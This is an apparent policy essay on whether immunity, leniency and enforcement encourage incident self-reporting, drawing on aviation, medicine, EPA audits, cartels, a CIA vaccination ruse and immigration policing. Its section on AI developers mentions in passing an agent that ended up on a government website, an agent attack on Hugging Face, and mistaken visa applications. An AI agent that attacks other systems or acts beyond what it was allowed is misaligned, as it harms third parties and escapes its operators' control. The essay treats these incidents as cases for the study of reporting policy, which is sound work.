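In 2000, Danish aviation organisations told a parliamentary committee that controllers were not reporting separation losses, in which aircraft come too close together, because they feared sanctions. Parliament passed a reporting law the next year. SKYbrary's *Flight Safety Reporting in Denmark* (2024) sets out its terms. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and airports must report safety events and can be fined if they do not. Those who report within 72 hours are immune from prosecution and discipline over the event unless it involved an accident, sabotage, gross negligence or substance abuse. Officials who reveal a reporter's identity commit an offence, and the reports are exempt from the freedom of information law. Employers may still retrain controllers or remove those who are no longer competent, as long as the purpose is not to punish them.

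The law also gives people a reason to report before they know what others will do. If a pilot reports a controller's mistake, the controller gets immunity only by also reporting the same event. Cartel members in the laboratory experiments confessed under similar pressure, because a partner might confess first.

The best source for the results is Denmark's *Implementation of a Mandatory, Confidential and Non-Punitive Reporting System for Civil Aviation* (2003), an official paper given to an international aviation conference two years after the law took effect. It records 3,617 reports in 2002. About 69 per cent concerned flight operations, a category that had grown by more than 75 per cent compared with the old scheme. The paper does not give the earlier count, but these figures imply roughly 1,400 flight operations reports a year under that scheme. About 24 per cent of the 2002 reports concerned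 air traffic control, including many events of a type that nobody had previously reported to the authority.

Hudson's *Drawing the Line*, a paper for the Dutch parliament, cites other Danish figures from Peter Majgård Nørbjerg, head of incident investigation at Naviair, which runs Danish air traffic control. Before the law, controllers reported only separation losses, about 15 a year. Two years after it, they were reporting 40 to 50 separation losses a year, about three times as many. Naviair also received 980 reports in the first year, 20 of them in the first 24 hours, but this total covers every type of event and so isn't comparable with the earlier 15.

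A threefold rise in two years is too large for traffic growth to explain, and real separation losses are unlikely to have tripled. Denmark's experience is therefore good evidence that the reform as a whole made people report more, but much weaker evidence that immunity alone did. Reporting became compulsory on the same day that reporters gained immunity, and the authority issued guidance telling each profession which events to report. Fines for not reporting and clear guidance might have produced much of the increase even without immunity. Denmark's paper attributes the increase to the combination of these measures.

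### The Schiphol prosecution

On 10 December 1998 a Delta Air Lines jet was accelerating for take-off in poor visibility at Amsterdam's Schiphol airport when its pilots saw a Boeing 747 under tow across the runway. They stopped in time, and none of the 138 people on board were injured (Flight Safety Foundation, 2001).

Two safety investigations of a 1998 incident at Amsterdam Schiphol mainly blamed the system around the controllers, including ambiguous buttons on a new panel and a coach who was also doing a supervisor's job. About two years after the incident, a prosecutor charged the trainee controller, the coach and an assistant with providing air traffic control in a dangerous manner. In 2001 a judge acquitted the assistant and gave the other two a choice between a fine of about $450 and 20 days in jail. An appeal court found all three guilty in September 2002 but imposed no punishment,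 according to SKYbrary's *B763, Delta Air Lines, Amsterdam Schiphol Netherlands, 1998* (2022).

SKYbrary adds that controllers' incident reports fell by 50 per cent during the proceedings, but gives no source. In spring 2004, an editorial in the trade magazine Flight International had already attributed the figure to the Dutch air traffic control agency, which employed the controllers. In an undated article written after the appeal, Moxon reported that Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, was citing the same figure. Moxon also quoted the Dutch agency's head, Eric Kroese: "We are still suffering because of it."

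None of these accounts gives the number of reports before or after, the years compared or the types of event. They also differ on timing, since the editorial dates the fall from the prosecution in 2000 while SKYbrary spreads it over the whole case. *The Need for a Just Culture in Aviation Safety Management* (2003), by the international controllers' federation IFATCA, argues that prosecution stops people reporting but does not include the figure, which would have supported its argument. The fall was probably real, because the agency was well placed to know how many reports it received. But the agency also opposed the prosecution of its staff, and a round figure of one half could describe anything from a small drop in a small number of reports to a collapse in reporting.

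Erik Merckx, Eurocontrol's head of safety enhancement, told Flight International that there had been no such fall across Europe. This rough comparison makes it more likely that the cause was Dutch rather than Europe-wide, though Eurocontrol's central reporting system was new and might have missed a fall elsewhere.

From January 2007, Dutch law required controllers and pilots to report safety events to the transport inspectorate, which checked every report for signs of intent or gross negligence and could refer suspected crimes to prosecutors. This was close to dual-purpose outreach, and members of parliament had worried that it would discourage reporting. The inspectorate counted 7,881 events in the first year, in line with its forecast, and referred none of them for prosecution, according to its own account, *Implementatie van de EU richtlijn (2003/42/EG)* (Zethof, 2008).

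The duty was new, so there was no earlier total to compare this with. The inspectorate also asked airlines, air traffic control and the pilots' and engineers' associations about reports within their own organisations, where most reports begin. None had seen a fall, and one had seen a clear rise. This is evidence that the power to refer reports for prosecution need not reduce reporting, at least while officials do not use it. During that year, prosecutors also met the inspectorate and the industry to work through invented and anonymised cases and discuss what would count as gross negligence. These meetings may have reassured people. However, the inspectorate relied on what the organisations told it and published none of their counts. Reports on about a quarter of the events also lacked the details needed to classify them by basic features such as aircraft type.

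### Two convictions in medicine

Medicine's best-known cases involve criminal convictions after a patient's death. In February 2011 six-year-old Jack Adcock died of sepsis in a Leicester hospital under the care of Hadiza Bawa-Garba, a trainee paediatrician. A jury convicted Bawa-Garba of gross negligence manslaughter in November 2015, and the judge gave a suspended two-year sentence. A medical tribunal suspended the doctor from practice. The General Medical Council, which regulates British doctors, thought this too lenient and persuaded the High Court to strike Bawa-Garba off in January 2018. The Court of Appeal reversed that decision in August 2018.

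Trainee doctors in Britain have to write reflections on their work, including their mistakes, and many doctors believed that prosecutors had used Bawa-Garba's against her. The Medical Protection Society, which had supported her defence, denied this, saying that the jury had not seen her electronic training portfolio and that the court had treated reflections written after the event as irrelevant. Some of the confusion was about a different document, a consultant's record of a conversation with her after the death. Accounts differ on how much that record was used in the case.

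The government asked Sir Norman Williams, a surgeon, to review how the law of gross negligence manslaughter applied to healthcare. The Williams review, published in June 2018, recommended that the General Medical Council lose its power to demand doctors' reflective notes in disciplinary cases. It did not recommend stopping criminal courts from obtaining the notes, although prosecutors' supposed use of them had caused the alarm.

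In early 2018 many doctors said that they would write blander reflections or stop writing them. Counting reflections would be a poor way to test whether they did, because trainees need reflections to progress and could write the same number but make them vaguer. The number of incident reports in the National Health Service would also be a poor test, because staff file those separately and nurses write many of them. It is also uncertain when any change would have begun. The jury reached its verdict in 2015, but the strongest reaction came more than two years later, after the High Court's decision.

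In December 2017, RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, took the paralysing drug vecuronium from an automated cabinet instead of the sedative Versed and gave it to a patient, Charlene Murphey, who died. Vaught admitted the error to hospital staff as soon as she learned of it. The hospital did not report it to state or federal regulators, who found out from an anonymous tip the following year. In March 2022 a jury convicted Vaught of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge later sentenced her to three years' probation. The hospital faced no criminal charge. Vaught's admissions, including a recorded interview with state investigators, were an important part of the prosecution's case.

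A nurse could reasonably conclude from this that admitting an error is dangerous. The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage honest reporting, but that was a prediction. Comparing error reports from before and after March 2022 would not test it cleanly, because nurses had known about the prosecution since early 2019 and the pandemic had since changed hospitals' staffing and workloads. A better study would use errors that leave a trace even if nobody reports them. For instance, automated medication cabinets record which drug a nurse took and whether they overrode the usual checks. Researchers could compare those records with prescriptions and calculate what share of the mismatches staff reported each month.

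### Law, publicity and trust

| Change | Before | After | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| US immunity for near-collision reports ends, December 1971 | Four years of immunity; no traceable count | "Fell dramatically"; no traceable count | Witnesses wanted to keep a later immunity |
| NASA takes over from the FAA, April 1976 | About one year; perhaps 150 reports a quarter | 1,464 in the first quarter | Pilots' and controllers' groups endorsed the new system |
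| US waiver narrows, 1979 | Three years; over 5,000 reports a year | About 32,000 a year by the late 1990s | Traffic and awareness grew; colleagues had to file separately |
| Danish immunity, August 2001 | About 15 separation losses a year | 40 to 50 a year after two years | Reporting became compulsory at the same time |
| Dutch prosecution, 2000 to 2002 | No traceable count | Half as many reports | Figure comes from the controllers' employer |
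| Dutch reporting duty, January 2007 | No comparable count | 7,881 events in one year; no fall in internal reports | Organisations described their own reporting |

The best evidence comes from the Danish reform and the move to NASA, and in both cases reporting rose after people gained credible protection. The evidence that reporting falls when protection fails is weaker. It consists mainly of the American collapse, for which there are no figures, and the Dutch halving, for which there is only a percentage.

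People's beliefs about the law often mattered more than the law itself. Dutch prosecutors charged the controllers under an existing law, so any fall in reporting came from seeing it enforced. British doctors reacted to a supposed use of reflective notes that the doctor's own defenders said had not happened. In 1979 Bond proposed to remove only the waiver and still keep reports from the FAA, but the president of the main pilots' union told members that nobody would report and then "have the FAA build a case against him". An authority that wants candour therefore has to consider how its actions will look to people who will never read the statute. However, the alarm of 1979 did not lead to a lasting fall in reports, which is a reason to be careful with predictions that professionals make during a dispute.

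Aviation's protections also apply mostly to individuals. A pilot who reports to NASA usually describes a small mistake. None of these cases shows how an airline would behave if it had to report a failure of its own management that could cost it much of its business.

### More reports and fewer accidents

Individual reports have led to fixes for specific hazards. Eisenbraun describes a pilot approaching Las Vegas at night who was told to descend to 3,500 feet and then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800. The pilot's report was the second of its kind that NASA had received, and the FAA changed its procedures after NASA alerted it. Other alerts led to a new surface for a slippery runway and corrections to out-of-date charts. NASA sent out 130 alerts in the reporting program's first quarter.

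The effect on accident rates is much less clear. The FAA's regional directors told Bond that the system had given them no significant new information, although the FAA was then trying to weaken the system. The number of reports is also a poor guide to danger. Moore notes that the FAA found no correlation between near-collision reports and actual collisions. In 1985, pilots and crews filed 758 near-collision reports, far more than in 1984, but there were 24 actual collisions, the second-lowest total in 20 years.

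Voluntary reporting can miss many incidents. In 2012 the FAA began recording every loss of separation automatically instead of relying on pilots and controllers to report them, and the annual number recorded doubled to 4,394, according to Bellamy (2013). The FAA attributed the increase to the new system. If that is correct, pilots and controllers had been reporting only about half of these events, although some of the rest may have been too brief for anyone to notice.

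Safety can also improve without more reporting. FlightGlobal reports that an independent study for Eurocontrol found European air traffic safety had improved in every respect except incident reporting and data sharing. Merckx blamed the poor reporting on the lack of legal protection in most European states. Better equipment, training and supervision were improving safety during the same years, and fatal accidents were so rare that even a useful reporting system might not have visibly reduced their number.

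## Statistical studies of companies that report their own violations

Pilots report to NASA, which cannot punish them, but American companies have reported their own breaches of environmental law to the agency that can fine them. Nearly 3,500 facilities did so between 1997 and 2003 under a single federal programme, according to Toffel and Short's *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2008), so the power to punish does not stop all disclosure. Researchers can study these disclosures because the agency records which companies reported violations and which it caught. It has no record of companies that found a violation and kept quiet, which weakens nearly every study.

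### The Environmental Protection Agency's offer

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divides a fine into two parts. One recovers what the company saved by breaking the rule, such as the price of a filter it never bought. The other, called the "gravity" component, is punishment. Under its 1995 Audit Policy, the EPA waives the punishment for companies that disclose their own violations but still collects the savings. *Should You Turn Yourself In?* (Stafford 2007) explains that if companies could keep the savings, they would have a reason to break rules deliberately and then confess.

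To get the full waiver, a company must:

- find the violation through an audit or similar systematic check that no law, permit or settlement required
- disclose it within 21 days, and before the EPA announces an inspection or anyone gives notice of a lawsuit
- correct it within 60 days, repair any harm and take steps to prevent a repeat
- have had no closely related violation at the same facility in the past three years
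- cooperate, which includes handing over the documents the EPA asks for.

The policy excludes violations that caused serious harm. A company that meets the other conditions but found the problem by chance gets 75 per cent off the punitive part of the penalty. The EPA also does not routinely ask companies for their audit reports, which should make them less afraid to look for problems.

### Do inspections prompt confessions?

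Short and Toffel (2008) found in *Coerced Confessions* that facilities were more likely to disclose a violation if regulators had recently taken one of several enforcement measures against them. An earlier version, *Turning Themselves In*, lists a recent inspection, an enforcement action and selection for an EPA initiative that brought closer scrutiny.

Some of these initiatives were a form of dual-purpose outreach. The EPA picked an industry, region or type of activity, encouraged facilities to re-examine their compliance with a particular rule and disclose what they found, and gave them extra attention from inspectors. These facilities disclosed more than others, the opposite of what a simple chilling effect would predict.

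Fear of getting caught may be only part of the reason inspected facilities report more of their own violations. The EPA sends inspectors where it expects to find violations, and a facility with many violations has more to report. Managers can also learn from an inspection about a rule they had overlooked.

Stafford studied about 631,000 hazardous waste facilities and also found that those with frequent inspections were more likely to disclose violations. But only 325 of the 631,000, or about one in 1,900, disclosed any environmental violation in 2001. Inspectors visited about 3 per cent of the facilities that year and found hazardous waste violations at roughly a third of those, or some 6,000 facilities, nearly 20 times the number that disclosed. Enforcement may well have increased disclosure, but only by a small number of facilities.

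Stretesky found no effect of inspections on disclosure. *Identifying Methods for Improving The Effectiveness of Audit Policies and Laws* compared 551 companies that disclosed violations in the 1999 and 2000 fiscal years with 551 that the EPA had caught. The disclosers had received more inspections, an average of 0.89 per facility over two years compared with 0.37, but they were also larger and had mostly broken different laws. After adjusting for such differences, Stretesky estimated that each additional inspection per facility multiplied the odds of disclosure by 1.04, with a margin of error from 0.94 to 1.16. The published version, *Corporate self-policing and the environment*, concludes that regulators can do relatively little to increase self-policing.

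That conclusion seems too strong. Every company in Stretesky's comparison group had been caught breaking a rule, and frequent inspections make getting caught more likely. Inspections could therefore have led many companies to disclose violations and still appear unrelated to disclosure, because they also added companies to the comparison group. Stafford's comparison is biased in the other direction, because it compares facilities that disclosed violations with all other facilities, including many that had none to disclose. The ideal comparison group would be companies whose violations were never discovered, but nobody can list them. The true effect of inspections probably lies between the two results, so it is likely to be positive but modest.

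Stretesky also looked at letters the EPA sent to companies in certain industries to tell them about the policy. About 31 per cent of the disclosers belonged to these industries, compared with 7 per cent of the companies the EPA caught. The letters' effect became statistically uncertain once Stretesky compared companies only with others in the same industry. Smaller companies seemed to respond more, perhaps because larger ones already employed lawyers who knew about the policy.

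### Mostly paperwork

*Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico's study of the Audit Policy, examined what violations companies were reporting. It compared about 3,400 violations from 137 disclosure cases between 1994 and 1999 with violations that the EPA had found itself. The EPA had handled some of the violations it found in its own administrative system and taken others to court.

| | Disclosed by companies | EPA administrative cases | EPA court cases |
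|---|---|---|---|
| Share that were reporting or record-keeping failures | 91.5% | About 18% | About 4% |
| Average fine per violation, before any discount | $5,674 | $17,800 | $527,236 |

The EPA had publicised a disclosure of 600 violations at 314 sites. In 511 of the violations, the telephone company GTE had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid. Disclosures of actual pollution were rare.

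Thirty-five of the 137 cases account for about nine-tenths of the violations, but Pfaff and Sanchirico found much the same pattern when they counted only one violation per case. A harder problem is that the EPA's own cases are not a random sample of violations. If inspectors seldom look for missing forms, paperwork failures could be the most common violation in the country and still be rare in the enforcement records. This cannot easily explain the difference in fines, however, because under nearly every law, disclosed violations carried lower average fines than the administrative cases.

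The design of the discount may explain much of the pattern. As in the self-reporting model, a company that stays silent expects to pay the chance of detection times the fine, p × F. If x is the share of the fine that is punishment, a company that confesses pays only the savings, (1 − x) × F. Confessing is therefore cheaper if

x > 1 − p.

The size of the fine doesn't affect whether confessing is worthwhile. In GTE's case, the punishment would have been $2.38 million and the savings were $52,264, about 2 per cent of the total, so confessing was worthwhile if the chance of detection was above about 2 per cent. For a factory that had avoided buying expensive pollution controls, the savings might make up half the fine, and the chance of detection would have to exceed 50 per cent.

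Private lawsuits may also have discouraged companies from confessing to more serious violations. Many environmental laws let citizens sue polluters. Pfaff and Sanchirico write that a failure to file a report generally cannot support such a suit once the company has corrected and disclosed it, whereas an illegal discharge into a river might. They also suggest that some companies confess to minor violations to distract the regulator from worse ones, but they could not test this with their data.

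### State privilege and immunity laws

Many companies considered the EPA's offer inadequate, and state legislatures offered them more protection. Oregon passed the first audit privilege law in 1993. By August 2001, 26 states had a privilege law, an immunity law or both. Privilege keeps a company's audit documents out of court, so it is a type of use restriction. Immunity is a safe harbour that waives penalties for companies that disclose and correct a violation. The EPA called the broader laws "secrecy and amnesty" and threatened to take back regulatory authority from states that adopted them.

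The evidence favours immunity over privilege as a way to encourage disclosure. Short and Toffel found that facilities with immunity were more likely to disclose, and Stafford found that state immunity laws had a statistically significant effect on disclosure. *Turning Themselves In* found some evidence that immunity helped but none that privilege did.

Privilege could still have made companies look harder for problems. These studies counted disclosures to the EPA, so they would miss a company that audited itself and fixed what it found without reporting it. The effects of privilege and immunity are also difficult to separate, because 20 of the 25 states with privilege laws had immunity laws too. Legislatures chose whether to pass these laws, and a business-friendly state might already have had lighter enforcement, which would also affect how many companies reported violations.

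### How disclosers behaved afterwards

Toffel and Short tested whether companies that reported their own violations later polluted less. They matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with others in the same industry that had identical records of inspections, violations and enforcement actions over the previous two years. The full sample had 19,986 facilities. The researchers then tracked accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from a ruptured tank, for up to five years.

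Accidental releases fell by 20 per cent at facilities that had disclosed, relative to those that had not. Almost all the evidence of improvement came from facilities with clean recent records, where releases fell by 23 per cent. At facilities with recent violations, releases fell by 7 per cent, which could easily be due to chance. The version Toffel and Short published in 2011 reports that disclosers also improved their legal compliance.

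Matching facilities on their past records does not account for a company's plans. A new manager determined to clean up a plant might both report its old violations and replace its tanks, in which case the reporting would be a sign of reform rather than its cause. The facilities also reported their own accidental releases, though better record-keeping after disclosing a violation would tend to raise the count. A less encouraging result came from 178 facilities in the chemical industry, where those that used the Audit Policy had much the same later trends in toxic emissions as those that did not.

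Disclosers also received fewer inspections. Toffel and Short found that inspections fell by 17 per cent overall, but only facilities with clean records saw the drop. Stafford found that inspections fell more at facilities with poor records. The two studies covered different laws and periods, which may explain the disagreement. EPA staff also disagreed about how to treat disclosers. One inspector said a confession would make her less suspicious, while another thought that a facility with one mistake was "probably making mistakes in other areas".

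Reducing inspections of companies that report their own violations could backfire, because regulators' attention may be what makes these companies keep their promises. Short found that monitoring worked better than warnings for companies that had committed to police themselves, according to *Virtue or Else* in the Stanford Social Innovation Review.

### Cartels and the race to confess

The US Justice Department has offered leniency to members of price-fixing cartels since 1978, but the programme became popular only after a reform in 1993. A company that confesses and cooperates fully can now escape criminal fines, and its cooperating employees can escape prison, even if an investigation has already begun. Only one company per cartel can receive amnesty, so each member has to worry that another will confess first, as players did in the laboratory cartels.

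Nobody can count undiscovered cartels, so *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) models how discoveries should change if the policy worked. Better detection should cause a jump in discoveries soon after the reform. If leniency also deterred companies from forming cartels, discoveries should later fall because there would be fewer cartels to find. Miller applied the model to every cartel charge the department brought over 20 years. Discoveries peaked after the reform and then declined, and statistical tests were consistent with both better detection and stronger deterrence.

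This evidence comes from one reform in one country, and prosecutors' priorities may have changed at about the same time. Surviving cartels may also have become better at hiding, which would reduce discoveries without reducing cartels. Brenner's similar study of the European Union's programme found no comparable evidence.

More recent trends are just as hard to interpret. Vasant and Hirst (2024), in *US, EU cartel enforcers seeing uptick in immunity applications*, report that the department's top cartel enforcer called its programme thriving and that applicants often found another cartel member had already applied. The law firm Allen & Overy, in *Immunity and leniency pipeline continues general decline*, describes a decline. A decline could mean that companies were more afraid to confess or had formed fewer cartels.

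Companies that confess may still not disclose everything. At an OECD discussion in 2023, Bill Baer, a former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said that lawyers had become more strategic about leniency applications and were withholding information. In Austria, the construction company Strabag confessed and received a reduced fine of €45.4 million. The country's supreme court later ordered a review after new information suggested that Strabag had left out key facts, and Allen & Overy reported that the fine could rise to €181.5 million. Leniency can therefore lead a company to confess only in part, unless the authority can check its account and withdraw the discount.

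Private lawsuits can discourage companies from seeking leniency, because a company that admits to price-fixing can be sued by its customers. American law normally lets them recover three times their losses. In 2004 Congress reduced this to actual losses for a leniency recipient that helps the plaintiffs, which made confessing less expensive while still compensating victims.

### Other corporate crimes

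The Justice Department makes a similar offer for crimes such as bribery and fraud, but does not limit it to one company. Under its Criminal Division's policy, as revised in May 2025, prosecutors will decline to charge a company that voluntarily reports misconduct, cooperates fully and fixes the problem. The company must still give up its profits from the crime and compensate victims. A report counts as voluntary only if the company makes it before an investigation is imminent and did not already have a duty to make it to the department. Aggravating circumstances, such as a particularly serious offence, can disqualify a company. Companies that narrowly miss these conditions can expect an agreement not to prosecute and a reduced fine.

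The department publishes its decisions not to prosecute under the policy, usually only a few a year. The small number is weak evidence that the policy has failed. Few companies may discover crimes they could hide, or many may do so and stay silent. Some of the companies that came forward might have done so without the policy.

Evidence from corporate accounting is less favourable to enforcement. Pfarrer, Smith and colleagues (2008), in *Coming Forward*, studied more than 2,500 public companies over eight years, 170 of which voluntarily corrected earnings figures after wrongdoing. Companies were more likely to do so under informal pressure from others in their industry, and less likely in response to formal regulatory sanctions. One possible reason is that shareholders see a correction immediately and can sue, while the company has no guarantee of a reduced penalty. Companies that had seen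 regulators punish others might then have concluded that correcting their own figures was dangerous.

### Would AI developers respond in the same way?

Richard Powers, then a senior official in the antitrust division, said that leniency needs severe sanctions, a strong fear of detection, and transparent, predictable enforcement policies. The department supplements the discount with aggressive investigative techniques to increase cartel members' risk of detection, according to its note for the OECD's *The Future of Effective Leniency Programmes* (2023). AI developers in 2026 only partly face the conditions Powers described.

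Predictability is the weakest of them. A company with unreported batteries can look up the rule it has broken and estimate the fine, but a developer whose agent ends up on a government website may not know whether it has broken any law. There may be no set penalty for an authority to waive, yet the developer may still fear an open-ended claim like California's nuisance suit against OpenAI. Federal computer crime law generally requires intent, so it is unclear whether a developer that lost control of an agent would have committed a crime it could report to the Justice Department.

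The risk of detection varies by incident. Victims and outside researchers may notice an agent that attacks another company, but no American regulator routinely inspects developers' logs as the EPA inspects factories. The environmental studies suggest that developers would seldom volunteer incidents that stayed inside the company, even for a reduced penalty. If they did report any, they would probably start with the mildest.

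No single authority could waive all the claims an AI developer might face. The EPA had a milder version of this problem, and companies mostly reported violations that were unlikely to lead to private suits. Congress had to change the law on damages to reduce the problem for cartels.

The usual conditions for leniency would also exclude some of the most important incidents. If an AI regulator had copied the EPA's rules, OpenAI's announcement of the attack on Hugging Face would probably not have qualified, because the FBI already knew of the attack and the harm was arguably serious. Incidents that a developer found through legally required monitoring would not qualify either. Anthropic's mistaken visa applications might have met every condition, but there was no clear violation, so there would have been no fine to reduce.

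## Outreach that also served investigators: vaccination, policing and counter-terrorism

Companies that confessed to the Environmental Protection Agency knew that it could fine them, but members of the public often know less about the officials who approach them. A health worker, police officer or federal agent may offer a service or a friendly conversation while also gathering information for an investigation. People may discover this second purpose later, suspect it without proof, or know about it from the start. Researchers have studied how people respond in each situation, though the people they studied had little in common with AI companies.

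### The CIA's vaccination campaign in Pakistan

In the summer of 2010 the CIA suspected that Osama bin Laden was living in a compound in Abbottabad, Pakistan. It wanted to compare DNA from the children there with DNA from bin Laden's sister, who had died in Boston. *In Vaccines We Trust?* (Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann, 2021) recounts that the agency recruited a Pakistani doctor, Shakil Afridi, who hired health workers without telling them the real purpose. In March 2011 they began giving children hepatitis B vaccine in a poor part of the city, and a few weeks later they moved to the suburb where the compound was. It is still unclear whether they obtained any DNA. American forces killed bin Laden in May, and The Guardian revealed the scheme on 11 July.

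The Pakistani Taliban already claimed that vaccines were a plot to sterilise Muslims. They then cited Afridi, whose vaccination work really had been a cover for spying, in a religious edict warning that polio workers could be spies too.

A simple comparison of national vaccination rates before and after July 2011 would have mixed the effect of the news with everything else that changed in Pakistan. Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann therefore combined two comparisons. One was between children of different ages. Most children who received a first polio dose did so within three months of birth, so parents of children born after July 2011 decided after the news, while parents of children born before March 2011 had mostly decided already. The other comparison was between districts, ranked by their vote in 2008 for a coalition of Islamist parties close to the Taliban. Parents in districts with a high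 Islamist vote were probably more likely to hear the Taliban's propaganda and to believe it. In its simplest form, the estimate is

(change in high-vote districts) − (change in low-vote districts).

Anything that affected all districts equally, such as a national vaccine shortage, cancels out. The method assumes that without the revelation, vaccination would have followed a similar path in both kinds of district, as it had before.

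Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann used a household survey covering 18,795 children under two, and counted a vaccination only if the interviewer had seen it on the child's vaccination card. The share of children with a first polio dose fell by 5.8 percentage points, from an average of 42 per cent, for each extra standard deviation (the typical difference between districts) in Islamist support. The shares with a first measles dose and a first dose against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough each fell by 5.4 points. Vaccination rates fell by 23 to 39 per cent, depending on the vaccine, in districts near the top of the ranking for Islamist support relative to those near the bottom. Polio cases also rose more in districts with more Islamist support, though the case counts covered only four years.

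These figures show how much further vaccination fell in some districts than in others, so they would not reflect a slight rise in suspicion among parents everywhere. But in the quarter of districts with the least Islamist support, vaccination rates at each age looked much the same before and after the news.

This suggests the news alone did limited damage. The falls were also larger where more people got their news from religious leaders, relatives and traditional gatherings instead of the mainstream media, which had covered the CIA's scheme well. That evidence is weaker because it comes from a survey two years after the news broke. Still, the most likely explanation is that the Taliban's campaign did much of the harm and the CIA had made that campaign believable.

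Martinez-Bravo and Stegmann also tested other explanations. The number of vaccination drives did not fall more in districts with high Islamist support, so parents seem to have refused vaccines that were still on offer. Controlling for local violence involving the Taliban left the estimates unchanged, which is evidence against fear of Taliban reprisals as the cause. The fall in first polio doses was larger for girls (7.3 points) than for boys (4.5 points). Fear of reprisals would have given parents little reason to treat daughters differently, but the sterilisation rumour might have, because it was often about girls.

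The distrust spread to kinds of medicine that had played no part in the search for bin Laden. In districts with more Islamist support, parents of sick children became less likely to consult formal medical workers and more likely to turn to spiritualists, homeopaths and other informal healers. The use of traditional birth attendants rose by 3.8 percentage points, or 11 per cent of the average, for each standard deviation of Islamist support.

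The effect weakened for children born after mid-2012, around the time vaccination teams began carrying religious endorsements and working with local clerics. Trust may therefore recover within a few years if people the public already trusts vouch for the service. The White House announced that the CIA had pledged not to use vaccination programmes as cover again, but only after the deans of 12 American public-health schools protested in January 2013.

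### Reporting crime to police who work with immigration officers

In the United States, local police have at times worked openly with federal immigration authorities. Under a programme called Secure Communities, which began in 2008, the fingerprints of anyone the police arrested went to immigration officials as well as the FBI. The officials could ask the local jail to hold the person for possible deportation. A victim who called the police wasn't under arrest, but many immigrants feared that any contact could expose them or a relative. *The effect of immigration enforcement on crime reporting* (Jácome, 2022) cites a survey of more than 2,000 Latinos in which 44 per cent said this fear would make them less likely to contact the police after a crime.

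By 2014 more than 100 local governments had limited or ended their cooperation, and in July 2015 the federal government replaced Secure Communities with a narrower programme focused on people convicted of serious crimes. Jácome used this change to study crime reporting in Dallas, where about 40 per cent of residents were Hispanic. The new programme made it safer for many immigrants to report a crime without reducing the risks of committing a serious one, so a rise in reports would probably reflect greater willingness to call the police.

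Jácome compared reports from Hispanic residents with reports from Black and white residents of the same neighbourhoods, whom the change should not have affected. After the programme began, Hispanic residents reported about 4 per cent more serious crimes than the comparison predicted, or roughly 1,200 extra over a year and a half. The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error from about zero to 7.5 per cent. Dividing the city by police beats instead of census areas gave a larger estimate of 7 per cent. The share of suspects who were Hispanic in crimes reported by other residents stayed about the same, so a rise in offending by Hispanic people is unlikely to explain the increase.

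The increase came from crimes such as burglary and theft. Reports of assaults and other serious crimes without a financial motive did not rise. Jácome suggests that victims had already been reporting the worst crimes and that lower risk mattered most to those who were undecided about reporting. If so, openly attaching a second purpose to reporting mainly suppresses reports that people think are barely worth making, which for AI developers would be near misses and minor incidents.

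Immigration officials started narrowing their enforcement when they announced the new programme, but reports rose only after it formally began months later. A quiet change in practice may therefore do little for disclosure until people hear about it and believe it will last. Federal officials also visited Dallas to promote the programme, so some of the rise could be due to their reassurance as well as the lower risk.

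#### Studies that found no effect

Jácome notes that Cox and Miles, and later Hines and Peri, found that Secure Communities, an immigration enforcement program, did not change the share of reported crimes that police solved. But this share can stay the same even when victims report fewer crimes, because unreported crimes are missing from both the number solved and the total. In Dallas, the share hardly changed when reporting rose.

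Total reported crime did not change under Secure Communities either. In *Immigration Enforcement and Public Safety*, Gonçalves, Jácome and Weisburst (2024) found that Hispanic victims became less likely to report crimes while crimes against Hispanic people increased, and the two changes cancelled out in the police figures. They used a national survey that asks people about crimes they have suffered and whether they told the police, so it covers crimes missing from police records. A count of AI incident reports can also stay the same when incidents increase but people become less likely to report them.

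The fall in reporting may have caused the rise in crime, because offenders run less risk if their victims avoid the police. Gonçalves and colleagues found that it explained much more of the increase than changes in unemployment, wages and the make-up of the population did. *Community Engagement and Public Safety*, a 2026 Census Bureau working paper, reaches the same conclusion about Secure Communities. People afraid of the government may also hide crimes from a government survey interviewer, which would probably make the true fall in reporting larger than the estimate.

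The Center for Immigration Studies, which favours lower immigration, has used survey data to argue that immigrants are not especially reluctant to report crime. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *When immigrants are and aren’t afraid of reporting crime* objects that the data cannot cover domestic violence, where other research finds that victims stay silent when police work with federal officials. Comparing immigrants with other residents also cannot show whether the enforcement programme reduces reporting, because immigrants could report as often as their neighbours and still report less than they would without the programme.

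The studies that followed victims' decisions therefore provide better evidence than those that relied on police totals. They suggest that open cooperation with immigration enforcement reduces reporting, although the effect in Dallas was small overall and probably larger among those with the most to lose. Jácome calculates that if only unauthorised immigrants changed their behaviour, the 4 per cent rise in reporting would mean a 16 per cent rise among them.

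### Surveys of Muslim New Yorkers and Londoners

After the attacks of September 2001, American police and federal agents wanted Muslim communities to report possible terrorists, and also watched those communities for suspects. Tyler, Schulhofer and Huq (2010), in *Legitimacy and Deterrence Effects in Counterterrorism Policing*, studied how this affected people's willingness to help. They interviewed 300 Muslims in New York by telephone between March and June 2009.

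About half of those interviewed believed that the police sometimes or often placed informants in mosques and community organisations, and a similar share believed that the police monitored calls or emails. Most still said they would cooperate, with 82 per cent likely to go to the police if they saw dangerous terrorism-related activity and 96 per cent saying they would report somebody they overheard discussing a plan to plant explosives. They were more hesitant about ambiguous behaviour, and only 48 per cent would report a person who left a mosque without explanation.

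Tyler and colleagues then looked at which beliefs best predicted willingness to help. The table shows how much of the variation between people each group of questions explained on its own.

| Questions about | Willingness to work with police | Willingness to report threats |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of policing and policymaking | 10% | 9% |
| General attitudes to authority | 11% | 11% |
| Identification with America | 7% | 12% |
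| Police tactics and effectiveness | 3% | 4% |
| Religious identity and practice | 1% | 2% |

People who thought the police acted fairly were more willing to work with them, and people who thought officials listened to their community before setting policy were more willing to report threats. Believing that the police used informants or surveillance made no significant difference to either kind of willingness once the researchers accounted for the other answers. Public searches and harassment were more strongly associated with a sense of unfair treatment than secret monitoring was.

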